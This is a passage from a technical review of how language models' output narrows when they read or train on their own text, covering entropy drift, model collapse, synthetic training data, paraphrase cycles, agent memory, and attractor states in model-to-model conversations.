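G. and Lindsey tested how a single token affects the model's next prediction. They fixed a context where the model's next-token entropy was $H$, added one token from one of 20 ranks in the model's distribution, and measured the new entropy, $H'$. In one chat context, they tried the most likely token, "were", as well as "lived" and the more surprising "built". Because the context stayed fixed, any difference between the resulting entropies came from the added token.

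If $S$ is the surprisal of that token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+b.$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprisal, which measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The constant $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to this excess, and $b$ is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

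As a made-up example, suppose $H$ is 2 nats, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is zero. A token with a surprisal of 4 nats has a relative excess of 1, so entropy rises by 10 percent to 2.2 nats. A token with a surprisal of 1 nat has a relative excess of $-0.5$, so entropy falls by 5 percent to 1.9 nats.

At temperature 1, these rises and falls cancel on average because entropy is the expected surprisal. The average excess is therefore zero, and the expected relative change is $b$. At a lower temperature, the average excess is negative. For the coin at a temperature of 0.5, average surprisal is 0.13 nats against an entropy of 0.325, a relative excess of about $-0.59$. With $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at zero, entropy would fall by about 6 percent on average after one token.

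According to this relation, entropy can drift lower only if the temperature is below 1 or $b$ is negative. G. and Lindsey fitted the line to the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text, and the post-trained model with chat formatting. The value of $a$ was similar in all three fits, but $b$ was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative only with chat formatting. The base model's near-zero $b$ is consistent with its roughly flat entropy at temperature 1.

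The line describes one step and does not predict how entropy changes over a long run. If $b$ were $-0.05$ and applied again at every token, entropy would drop by more than 99 percent within 100 tokens. But a real reply keeps reaching points where several continuations are plausible, such as the start of a new sentence.

The chat data are also limited to 20 contexts, and in each the added token was the first one of the reply, whereas the web data came from passages of running text. The first word of a reply can determine much of what follows, so some of the fall in entropy may be specific to that position. Establishing drift would require repeating the test at many points in long replies.

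### Changing the surprise signal inside the model

G. and Lindsey also looked for a signal inside the network that could link a surprising token to a less confident prediction. They grouped the network's internal activations by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged each group. They then shifted the activations toward one of these averages without changing the text. Shifting them toward high surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction, and shifting them toward low surprisal lowered it.

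The same method found activations that tracked the model's output entropy, but shifting them across averages that ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The surprise signal thus appears to help cause the change in confidence, while the entropy signal mostly accompanies it. How the surprise signal produces its effect is still unknown.

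G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models well behind the current frontier. They did not test agents, whose contexts also contain tool output. If the fitted relation held for agents, an unexpected error message would raise entropy and could interrupt a decline. But G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the effect behaves when a model's own text and outside text alternate so closely.

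## Models trained on text that models wrote

The narrowing described so far happens to one model, but a longer feedback loop forms when one model's output becomes training text for the next. Repeating this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations. In some experiments the generated text also becomes easier to predict. The mathematics suggests that this is caused by something other than a general pull toward predictable states, though it looks like evidence of one.

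### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case replaces the language model with a bell curve, which has only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $M$ samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw $M$ samples from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that gives the samples the lowest average surprisal, so it corresponds to pretraining. Its mean and variance are

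$$\mu_{t+1}=\frac1M\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2=\frac1M\sum_j(x_j-\mu_{t+1})^2.$$

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from:

$$\sum_j(x_j-\mu_{t+1})^2=\sum_j(x_j-\mu_t)^2-M(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is $M\sigma_t^2$ and the second is $\sigma_t^2$. Dividing by $M$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\sigma_t^2.$$

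With $M=100$, the variance falls by an average of 1 percent per generation, so about 37 percent ($0.99^{100}$) is left after 100 generations. A bell curve's entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so this drop lowers it by 0.5 nats.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ when computing the variance cancels this average loss exactly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance of each chain still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, but multiplying by both leaves 0.75 of the original variance. A few chains with growing variance keep the average up while the typical chain's variance shrinks, to about 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations of 100 samples each. Without the correction, it shrinks to about 13 percent.

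Large samples make all of this very slow. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes about a million generations to fall to 37 percent of its initial value.

### Rare words disappear first

Now let the model be a list of word frequencies, which each generation estimates from $M$ words generated by the previous one. A word with probability $q$ is missing from the sample with probability $(1-q)^M$, or roughly $e^{-Mq}$. A word expected to appear once therefore has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never come back. The frequency of a word expected to appear a thousand times typically rises or falls by only about 3 percent.

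Suresh and colleagues' formula gives the chance that a rare word in a large corpus survives:

| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 10 generations | Survives 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

In the end only one word is left. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) shows that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original share of the text. The last word is usually a common one because common words start with more copies. The process itself doesn't favour them, because every word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next.

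In the earlier example with equally common tokens A and B, this kind of resampling would leave half the chains with only A and half with only B. A gains no advantage from being followed by text that is easy to predict. Each chain becomes perfectly predictable only because the alternatives were lost by chance.

### Errors that push in one direction

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish this sampling error from two others. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. On its own, that error happens only once, because the next generation's data already have one hump. Training can also miss the best fit the model could represent, for example because the optimiser is biased, and this error can recur in every generation.

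Xu, He and Cheng (2025, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*) describe retraining as a random walk in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the fitting method can bias its direction. If the fit is unbiased, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to prevent collapse. A biased fit is worse because its errors accumulate instead of partly cancelling.

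A sampling rule that favours likely tokens has a similar effect. The coin with a 0.9 probability of heads has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of heads. If each generation samples at a temperature of 0.5 and the next model learns the result perfectly, the odds square each time, to 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1. This happens even with unlimited data, and it always favours the side already ahead.

### Ten generations of a small model

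The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues combined several of these effects. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then read each 64-token block of the original training text and wrote the next 64 tokens. The researchers trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. They repeated this up to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

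When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity on the human-written test text rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and trained for longer, performance got only slightly worse.

Later models generated more text that was predictable under the first model (low perplexity), but they also made new errors, with a long tail of text that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation-0 model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the generation-9 model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

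The models generated text with five-way beam search, so every generation trained on text that the decoding rule had already narrowed. This experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues added a repetition penalty to test whether repeated phrases caused the damage, but the penalty made the models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

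New text on the internet doesn't delete the old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data at each generation with adding each model's output to everything that came before. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured the loss on held-out stories. For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the results were:

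| Model and training data | Loss, sampling at temperature 1 | Loss, sampling at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, original stories | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Fourth model, data accumulated | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model, data replaced | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Tenth model, data replaced | 2.91 | 9.85 |

With replacement, the tenth model's perplexity is about 18 at temperature 1 and about 19,000 at temperature 0.3. Most of the damage at the lower temperature therefore came from the sampling rule.

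Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on. To check whether quantity alone explains the benefit, the researchers trained a fourth model on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by the third model. Its loss was 2.18, lower than with a fixed-size replacement but higher than the first model's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models.

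Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If $c$ is the first model's expected error, the error after $n$ generations is

$$cn\ \text{with replacement},\qquad c\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\ \text{with accumulation}.$$

When data accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds only $c/i^2$ to the squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is $10c$ if each batch replaces the earlier data and $1.55c$ if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about $1.64c$, even though the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

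Accumulating data helps the bell curve just as much. Generation $t$ then removes an average of $1/(Mt^2)$ of the variance instead of $1/M$. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of the variance, which is 98 percent of the original for $M=100$. The paper also tests a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Test loss rose more than with full accumulation, then usually levelled off.

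Rare features may disappear even when average loss is stable. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers can agree on results like these and still disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. In one study of generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents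 collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted using only samples from the previous fit, its variance vanishes and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks. A chain of models can therefore move far from human text for reasons unrelated to predictability.

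The most pessimistic results come from the strictest definitions of collapse, which count any lasting harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that in a linear model, even a small share of low-quality synthetic data keeps error from falling as it would with real data alone. This is compatible with the bound on error for accumulated data. A model whose error settles at 1.6 times its starting level has collapsed under the strictest definitions, but not under those that require error to grow without limit.

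Researchers have not settled how much human text is enough to prevent collapse. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, estimate how much synthetic data a training mixture can include while still avoiding collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error for models pretrained on web text, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They do expect some rare material to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on both accumulation papers, so this is one side's assessment of the dispute, though that side concedes the loss of rare material, which matters most for output narrowing.

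### Synthetic data in current training

Developers now add model-written text to pretraining data on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that several organisations have used substantial computing power to build ever larger collections of rephrased web text. Most of the facts and subject matter in rephrased text come from the human-written original, so training on it differs from training a model on text that its predecessor wrote freely.

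In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no such advantage, and its best share was usually about 30 percent. Textbook-style chapters, which a model wrote from outlines, did notably worse on their own, and a mixture containing two thirds textbook-style text was worse than web text alone.

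The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, but adding it still helped, so a modest loss of variety in part of the data can be worth accepting. But Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so they didn't test what happens when each generation of models rephrases text written by the previous one.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise avoids model collapse by always mixing synthetic text with the original data. But it finds that the diversity gained from different prompts levels off at about 20 billion tokens, and that generated documents can follow the same template.

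Developers can also filter what goes into the next training set. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using a detector to find model-written text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) instead keeps synthetic data and has a verifier, such as a person or a better model, reject poor samples. It argues that the verifier prevents collapse by adding outside information. Whether the filtering improves the next model depends on the amount of data and the verifier's strictness and bias.

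A filter that uses no outside information can do more harm than sampling error. Suppose a filter keeps only samples within one standard deviation of the bell curve's mean. Even with unlimited data, the variance falls to 29 percent of its original value in one generation. Sampling error alone would be expected to leave 37 percent after 100 generations of 100 samples each. A filter that discards unusual text because a model gives it low probability risks reducing variety in the same way. Checking the answers to arithmetic problems is safer, because an unusual solution passes if it is correct.

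Quality can also be uneven even when the average is good. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that when models repeatedly learn from instructions they generated themselves, their strong skills may improve while their weak ones decline.

### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent with fixed weights can't undergo model collapse, because nothing it writes changes how the network turns a given input into probabilities. It may still get stuck by reading its own output, which is a separate process. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that variety between sentences can even increase when a fixed model repeatedly rewrites text.

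Collapse becomes relevant when developers retrain an agent on its own logs. Suppose an agent fixes bugs with method A in 90 percent of runs and method B in 10 percent, and each method works 60 percent of the time. If the developer trains the next version on the successful runs from a batch of 20, there is a 29 percent chance that none of them used method B. The next version would then probably use B less, although B works just as often as A. It might still know how to use B from pretraining, but its logs would contain even fewer examples of B for training the version after that. This can happen even if the agent has no preference for predictable results.

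*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a related decline in agents trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Their written reasoning can become formulaic and lose its connection to the task. *R-Diverse* (2026) examines models that write their own practice problems. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with an existing method, R-Zero, its average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. With a version that penalised recycled problems, and problems that tested the same skill in different words, the score kept rising and reached 52.6.

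Agents can also learn without retraining by saving notes on past tasks and reading them later. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake in these notes can lead an agent to write the same mistake again. For example, an agent that once found a key in a kitchen might write a rule to search kitchens first. Its next ten records would then all describe searches that began in kitchens, and a summary of those records might produce the same rule again. Deleting the original rule wouldn't remove its influence from the records.

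They compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, without changing the models' weights. These are the success rates on new tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments:

| What the agent stored | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Records of past runs | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Rules drawn from the records | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
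| Both records and rules | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

In the last row, the agent writes guidance for each task as needed and discards it afterwards. Across three sets of tasks and three models, this design beat the other three kinds of memory in eight of nine comparisons. The agent also uses past results to decide whether to write guidance at all, so discarding old rules may not account for the whole advantage. Storing both records and rules made Llama perform worse than it did with no memory, but gave Gemma its best result, so saved rules aren't always harmful.

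Checking what goes into memory helps here too. In tests of a driving agent, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that storing every run let errors spread to later tasks. An agent that strictly selected which runs to store at first did worse than one whose memory contained only correct examples, but overtook it after about 2,000 runs.

Both memory studies measured success rate rather than entropy or the variety of actions, so they show that errors can persist, but not that agents become more predictable. To test for feedback drift, an experimenter could give some agents their own records and others equally successful records from a different agent, then compare how quickly each group's range of actions narrows.

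## Models left running on their own output

Even a model with fixed weights can get stuck in a pattern, because each output becomes part of its next input. Researchers have tested this in closed loops that range from one model repeatedly rewording a sentence to agents with memory and no assigned task. Most of these loops settled into recognisable patterns, but few researchers checked whether the text also became easier for a model to predict.

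### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

In one of the simplest loops, a model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases its own paraphrase, and so on. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop for 15 rounds with eight models, starting from human-written text. Each prompt contained only the latest version. A sentence can be paraphrased in many ways, so the wording could have kept changing.

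GPT-4o-mini began to alternate between two phrasings. In round 7, in a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, it wrote of "a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating. It changed the phrase to "a protection to stop" in round 8 and changed it back in round 9.

To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. Let $T_i$ be the text after round $i$ and $d$ the edit distance, scaled so that identical texts have a distance of 0. The score is

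$$\tau = 1-\big(\text{average of } d(T_{i-2},T_i)\text{ from round 3 on}\big).$$

A text scores 1 if it repeats exactly every two rounds or never changes. On English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o-mini 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81, Llama-3-8B 0.72, Mistral-7B 0.71 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. The even-numbered versions resembled one another and so did the odd-numbered ones, which indicates a two-step cycle rather than an unchanging text.

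The text also became easier to predict. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version given the one before, and it fell over the rounds until it levelled off. For GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs, they report a perplexity of 1.19, or 0.17 nats per token. The reverse perplexity, which measures how easily a model could recover the previous version from the new one, started high and fell to about the same level.

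The design favoured this result, because in each round the model produced ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6 and the program kept the most probable one. The cycle weakened when the program instead kept a random candidate or the least probable one, but with the least probable one the text lost more of its original meaning.

A toy version shows the effect of the selection rule. Suppose a sentence has three possible wordings, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model must always choose one that differs from its input. If it picks the more probable of the remaining two, it ends up alternating between A and B forever. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it returns to the same wording after two rounds only about 55 percent of the time. Fixed probabilities and an instruction to change something are therefore enough to produce a cycle, and always picking the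 most probable alternative makes the cycle strict.

The toy model also predicts that a language model told to avoid its last two wordings should cycle through three. Wang and colleagues tested this by including the previous version in the prompt, and the text settled into a three-step cycle.

But the toy doesn't explain the falling perplexity, since its choices get no easier to predict once the cycle has begun. A likelier reason is that the first round does most of the work. Human text needs substantial rewording to match a model's preferred style, and Wang and colleagues observed that after the first round the models mostly swapped synonyms. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured this first step with newer models. Their rewrites of personal narratives lowered the perplexity that GPT-2, acting as an outside judge, assigned to the text:

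| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Change in surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 22.8 | |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | −0.04 nats |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet | 20.7 | −0.10 nats |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | −0.25 nats |

A single rewrite can show output narrowing but not drift. The paraphrase chains are the best evidence of feedback drift from any of these loops, because perplexity kept falling as the model paraphrased its own output. When four models took turns, the cycle persisted and the other models' successive paraphrases became easier and easier for Llama-3-8B to predict, so the drift didn't depend on a model reading its own words. This effect differs from the lower entropy that post-trained models show on their own text, and it suggests that different models tend toward similar wordings.

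Cycles also appeared in other tasks that a model can easily undo. Translating a paragraph back and forth scored 0.87, polishing it scored 0.86, and making informal text formal scored 0.65. Prompting the model to vary its grammar more reduced the paraphrase score from 0.80 to 0.67 and raised perplexity from 1.19 to 1.33, so instructions can weaken the pattern without removing it.

Models in the same short loop can narrow their output by very different amounts. In the word chain from *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, a model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and must supply another. Over 20,000 attempts, the Claude model produced five valid words and Gemini produced 13, eventually switching between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

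### Three copies of a model in conversation

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer loop, in which three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. The copies spoke in random order, and each could read recent messages and older ones that a search program retrieved from its memory. They ran this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

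The researchers divided every run into stretches of ten rounds and used an embedding model to turn each stretch into a list of numbers, $e_t$. Their main measure was the distance from the first stretch,

$$D_t = 1-\cos(e_t,e_1),$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. This distance rose early and then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192, so hundreds of rounds of conversation had ended up fairly close to where they began.

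To put the distance of 0.192 in context, Kong and colleagues took six open discussions from Reddit and had models discuss the same topics at the same length. The human discussions moved an average of 0.140 farther from their starting points than the model discussions did. New people with different knowledge can join a Reddit thread at any time, so part of this gap may come from the outside information they bring rather than from how people write.

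A conversation can keep changing after its distance levels off, so the researchers also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains and divides by the number of texts. The score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.038. On the same kind of score, models were 0.313 lower than people. Most of the narrowing relative to human discussion therefore seems to have been present from early on, with a small further decline as the models read their own text.

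Meanwhile, the vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds, the models introduced 0.70 new words per 100, about twice the rate expected from random draws at each run's own word frequencies. A reader who only looked for repeated phrases could have missed that the subject had hardly changed.

### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the prompts, allowed longer replies, removed the memory, added speakers, mixed models from different developers and inserted random material every 30 rounds. None of these reliably took conversations farther from their starting point. But most conditions had only three runs per model, and the correction for multiple comparisons was strict, so the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement.

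One intervention used reinforcement learning to reward diversity. Separate runs ended up farther apart in meaning, but in the transcripts each run had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times as large, yet the average embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This is probably because text sampled at a temperature of 2 is close to random, and an embedding model gives all such text much the same position. The runs would have been among the least predictable texts in the study by surprisal, even though their embeddings had converged almost completely.

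Two other tests give evidence about the cause. A single model talking to itself showed the same early movement and later slowing, so the pattern can occur without a conversation partner. When the researchers altered Llama-3-8B's internal activations to make it less compliant, its bias toward going along with others fell by 58 percent, but the conversations didn't become more varied.

They propose that copying is responsible. When they replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B, its induction heads, which copy continuations from earlier in the text, favoured sequences that had already dominated the conversation. Across 759 such events, the model's raw score for the expected continuation averaged 3.92 higher than for matched alternatives. A gap that size between two candidates for the same token makes the higher-scoring one about 50 times as likely. But the copying grew only modestly stronger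 over the conversation, and a replay through one small model can't show what kept the larger models in these patterns.

The models didn't all end up in the same state either. A classifier trained on separate, shorter runs could still identify which of the five models had written a passage. On average, it gave the correct model a probability of 0.994 for Claude Sonnet 5's passages and 0.724 for GPT-4-mini's, compared with 0.20 for guessing. In another comparison, all four models shifted toward asking questions, but three became emotionally warmer while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached.

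### Where debates end up

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found similar differences between models in debates. Each model debated a copy of itself on 20 controversial topics, with one copy in favour and one against, usually for 20 turns. After removing the part of each reply's embedding that came from the topic, they found that the replies started in a common region and had separated by model by the end.

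Their measure of this separation needs some care. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two sets and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ their centres, the score works out as

$$S_A=\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

Ko and Geiping read the scores as separation because every model scored above 1, but the formula can't give less than 1. Two models with the same centre and equal spreads would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are below that. Repeated runs are better evidence. Selected debates that started from three different random seeds ended in comparable regions, and the models still separated when the researchers dropped the opposing roles and let both copies discuss the topic.

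When paired with a different model, some models also shifted more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means it reaches its partner's usual endpoint, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.266. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing so more as well. In the discussions without assigned roles, each model's stated position settled at its own level rather than simply becoming more extreme. Grok 4.1 was more supportive of the propositions, and Haiku was slightly opposed.

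### Conversations that turn spiritual

In the best-known closed loop, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The model's 2025 system card, which describes its testing, reports that 90 to 100 percent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the models' own nature. The conversations then moved to effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji or messages that described only silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had emerged without intentional training.

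In 200 free conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The model also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions during automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. That phase therefore depends partly on a program that keeps prompting them after the conversation has reached a natural end.

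*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven newer or smaller models. Each model held five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the messages into six phases taken from earlier descriptions of the phenomenon. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual or symbolic phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models from several developers therefore reach this state, but models from the same developer can differ.

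### Character, agreement and feedback

Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. A simple equation shows how a trained character and a habit of agreement could combine. Let $w_n$ be the warmth of message $n$, $a$ the warmth a model contributes by itself, and $g$ the share of its partner's warmth that it returns. Then

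$$w_{n+1}=a+g\,w_n.$$

If $g$ is below 1, warmth settles at $a/(1-g)$. With $a=1$, a model that returns half of its partner's warmth settles at 2, and one that returns nine tenths settles at 10. With $a=0.1$, a model that returns nine tenths settles at only 1. A mild trait can therefore become extreme in conversation, but agreement can't amplify a trait the model lacks.

The differences between models are roughly consistent with this explanation. GPT-4.1 nano was the most easily influenced model in the debates, yet it mostly stayed out of the spiritual state, so agreement alone isn't enough. Grok 4.1 showed the least agreement in the debates, and its successor, Grok 4.3, also stayed out of the state, as did Haiku, which resisted its partners. But these comparisons combine two different kinds of conversation and, for Grok, two versions of the model. An experimenter could test the idea directly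 by reducing either warmth or agreement in one model and leaving everything else unchanged.

Kong and colleagues showed that conversations can stay near their starting point without a partner and with less compliance. This is evidence against agreement as the explanation for staying there, but they didn't test whether removing the partner or reducing compliance would prevent a spiritual ending. Copying may keep a conversation on its subject, while character and agreement determine which subject it reaches.

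All three explanations involve feedback, since each reply changes the next. Feedback alone isn't enough for feedback drift, because in the equation warmth can rise tenfold while the messages stay just as hard to predict.

### Agents with a memory and no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied agents rather than conversations. He gave six commercial models a memory they could write to and search, a way to message a human operator, and a prompt saying they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which became the start of the next cycle. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

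The agents neither stopped nor wandered at random. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Main activity | Runs |
|---|---|
| Building something over several cycles | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Testing hypotheses about its own behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

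One o3 agent began by studying ant colonies. It then proposed "negative pheromones" that would mark paths to avoid, worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by reading the code. All three o3 runs involved the same kind of activity, but the content kept developing.

The low temperatures, from 0 to 0.2, may explain part of that consistency because they make runs of the same model more alike. They also tend to lower entropy when a model reads its own text, so repetition would not have been surprising. Szeider included a warning for when an agent's reflections became too similar, but it rarely appeared in runs of ten cycles.

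In an unplanned test of self-prediction, a Gemini agent predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it read its notes first, recorded the prediction as false, and switched to predicting a broader category of action. An agent trying to make its own future predictable could easily have made the prediction true by sending the message. However, this is one anecdote, and the agent may have needed its notes to continue.

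Some informal experiments found more repetition. Strix, a personal assistant built on Claude, runs tests and publishes reports with its operator, Tim Kellogg. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, one of its reports, describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity" and then ran for 30 rounds without new input. The model kept listing things it could explore without exploring any of them. By a measure of word overlap, 47 percent of the run counted as collapsed, compared with 34 percent when the program periodically inserted a description of a persona. In another test, a four-line invented persona and 651 lines of an agent's real history led to about equal amounts of repetition, but on different themes.

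The model mattered at least as much as the persona. Llama-3.2-3B repeated the same code exactly, whereas Qwen3-235B stayed varied for 30 rounds without any insertions. In *The Boredom Experiments* (Strix), Qwen3-8B repeated itself in about half of the material when it answered directly, but not in the three runs where it reasoned first.

These tests are small. Strix first attributed some models' resistance to collapse to their mixture-of-experts design, but a closer comparison of two Qwen3 models gave the opposite result. The mixture-of-experts model had one collapsed stretch and the other model had none. The main measure counts shared words, so it would miss an agent that repeated its ideas in new language. The tests did not measure surprisal per token, which was listed as a later addition.

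### An attractor need not be easy to predict

Models returned to similar states in the spiritual conversations, the debates and the aimless agent runs, which is evidence of an attractor. Showing that the attractor is also predictable requires measuring the surprisal of the text, and of these loops, only the paraphrase chains had that measurement. Among the conversation studies, Kong and colleagues came closest, with a compression test that indicated that later text was increasingly derivable from the run's own history.

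Shared themes say surprisingly little about surprisal. Suppose a model writes replies of 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats, or 400 nats in total, and picks its theme from 1,000 equally likely ones. Since the reply reveals the theme,

$$H(\text{reply})=H(\text{theme})+H(\text{reply}\mid\text{theme}).$$

The theme accounts for $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. If the model starts writing about the same theme every time but otherwise varies as much as before, the total falls to 393 nats and the average falls from 2 to 1.97 nats per token. Surprisal would therefore barely change even if the model stopped varying its subject entirely.

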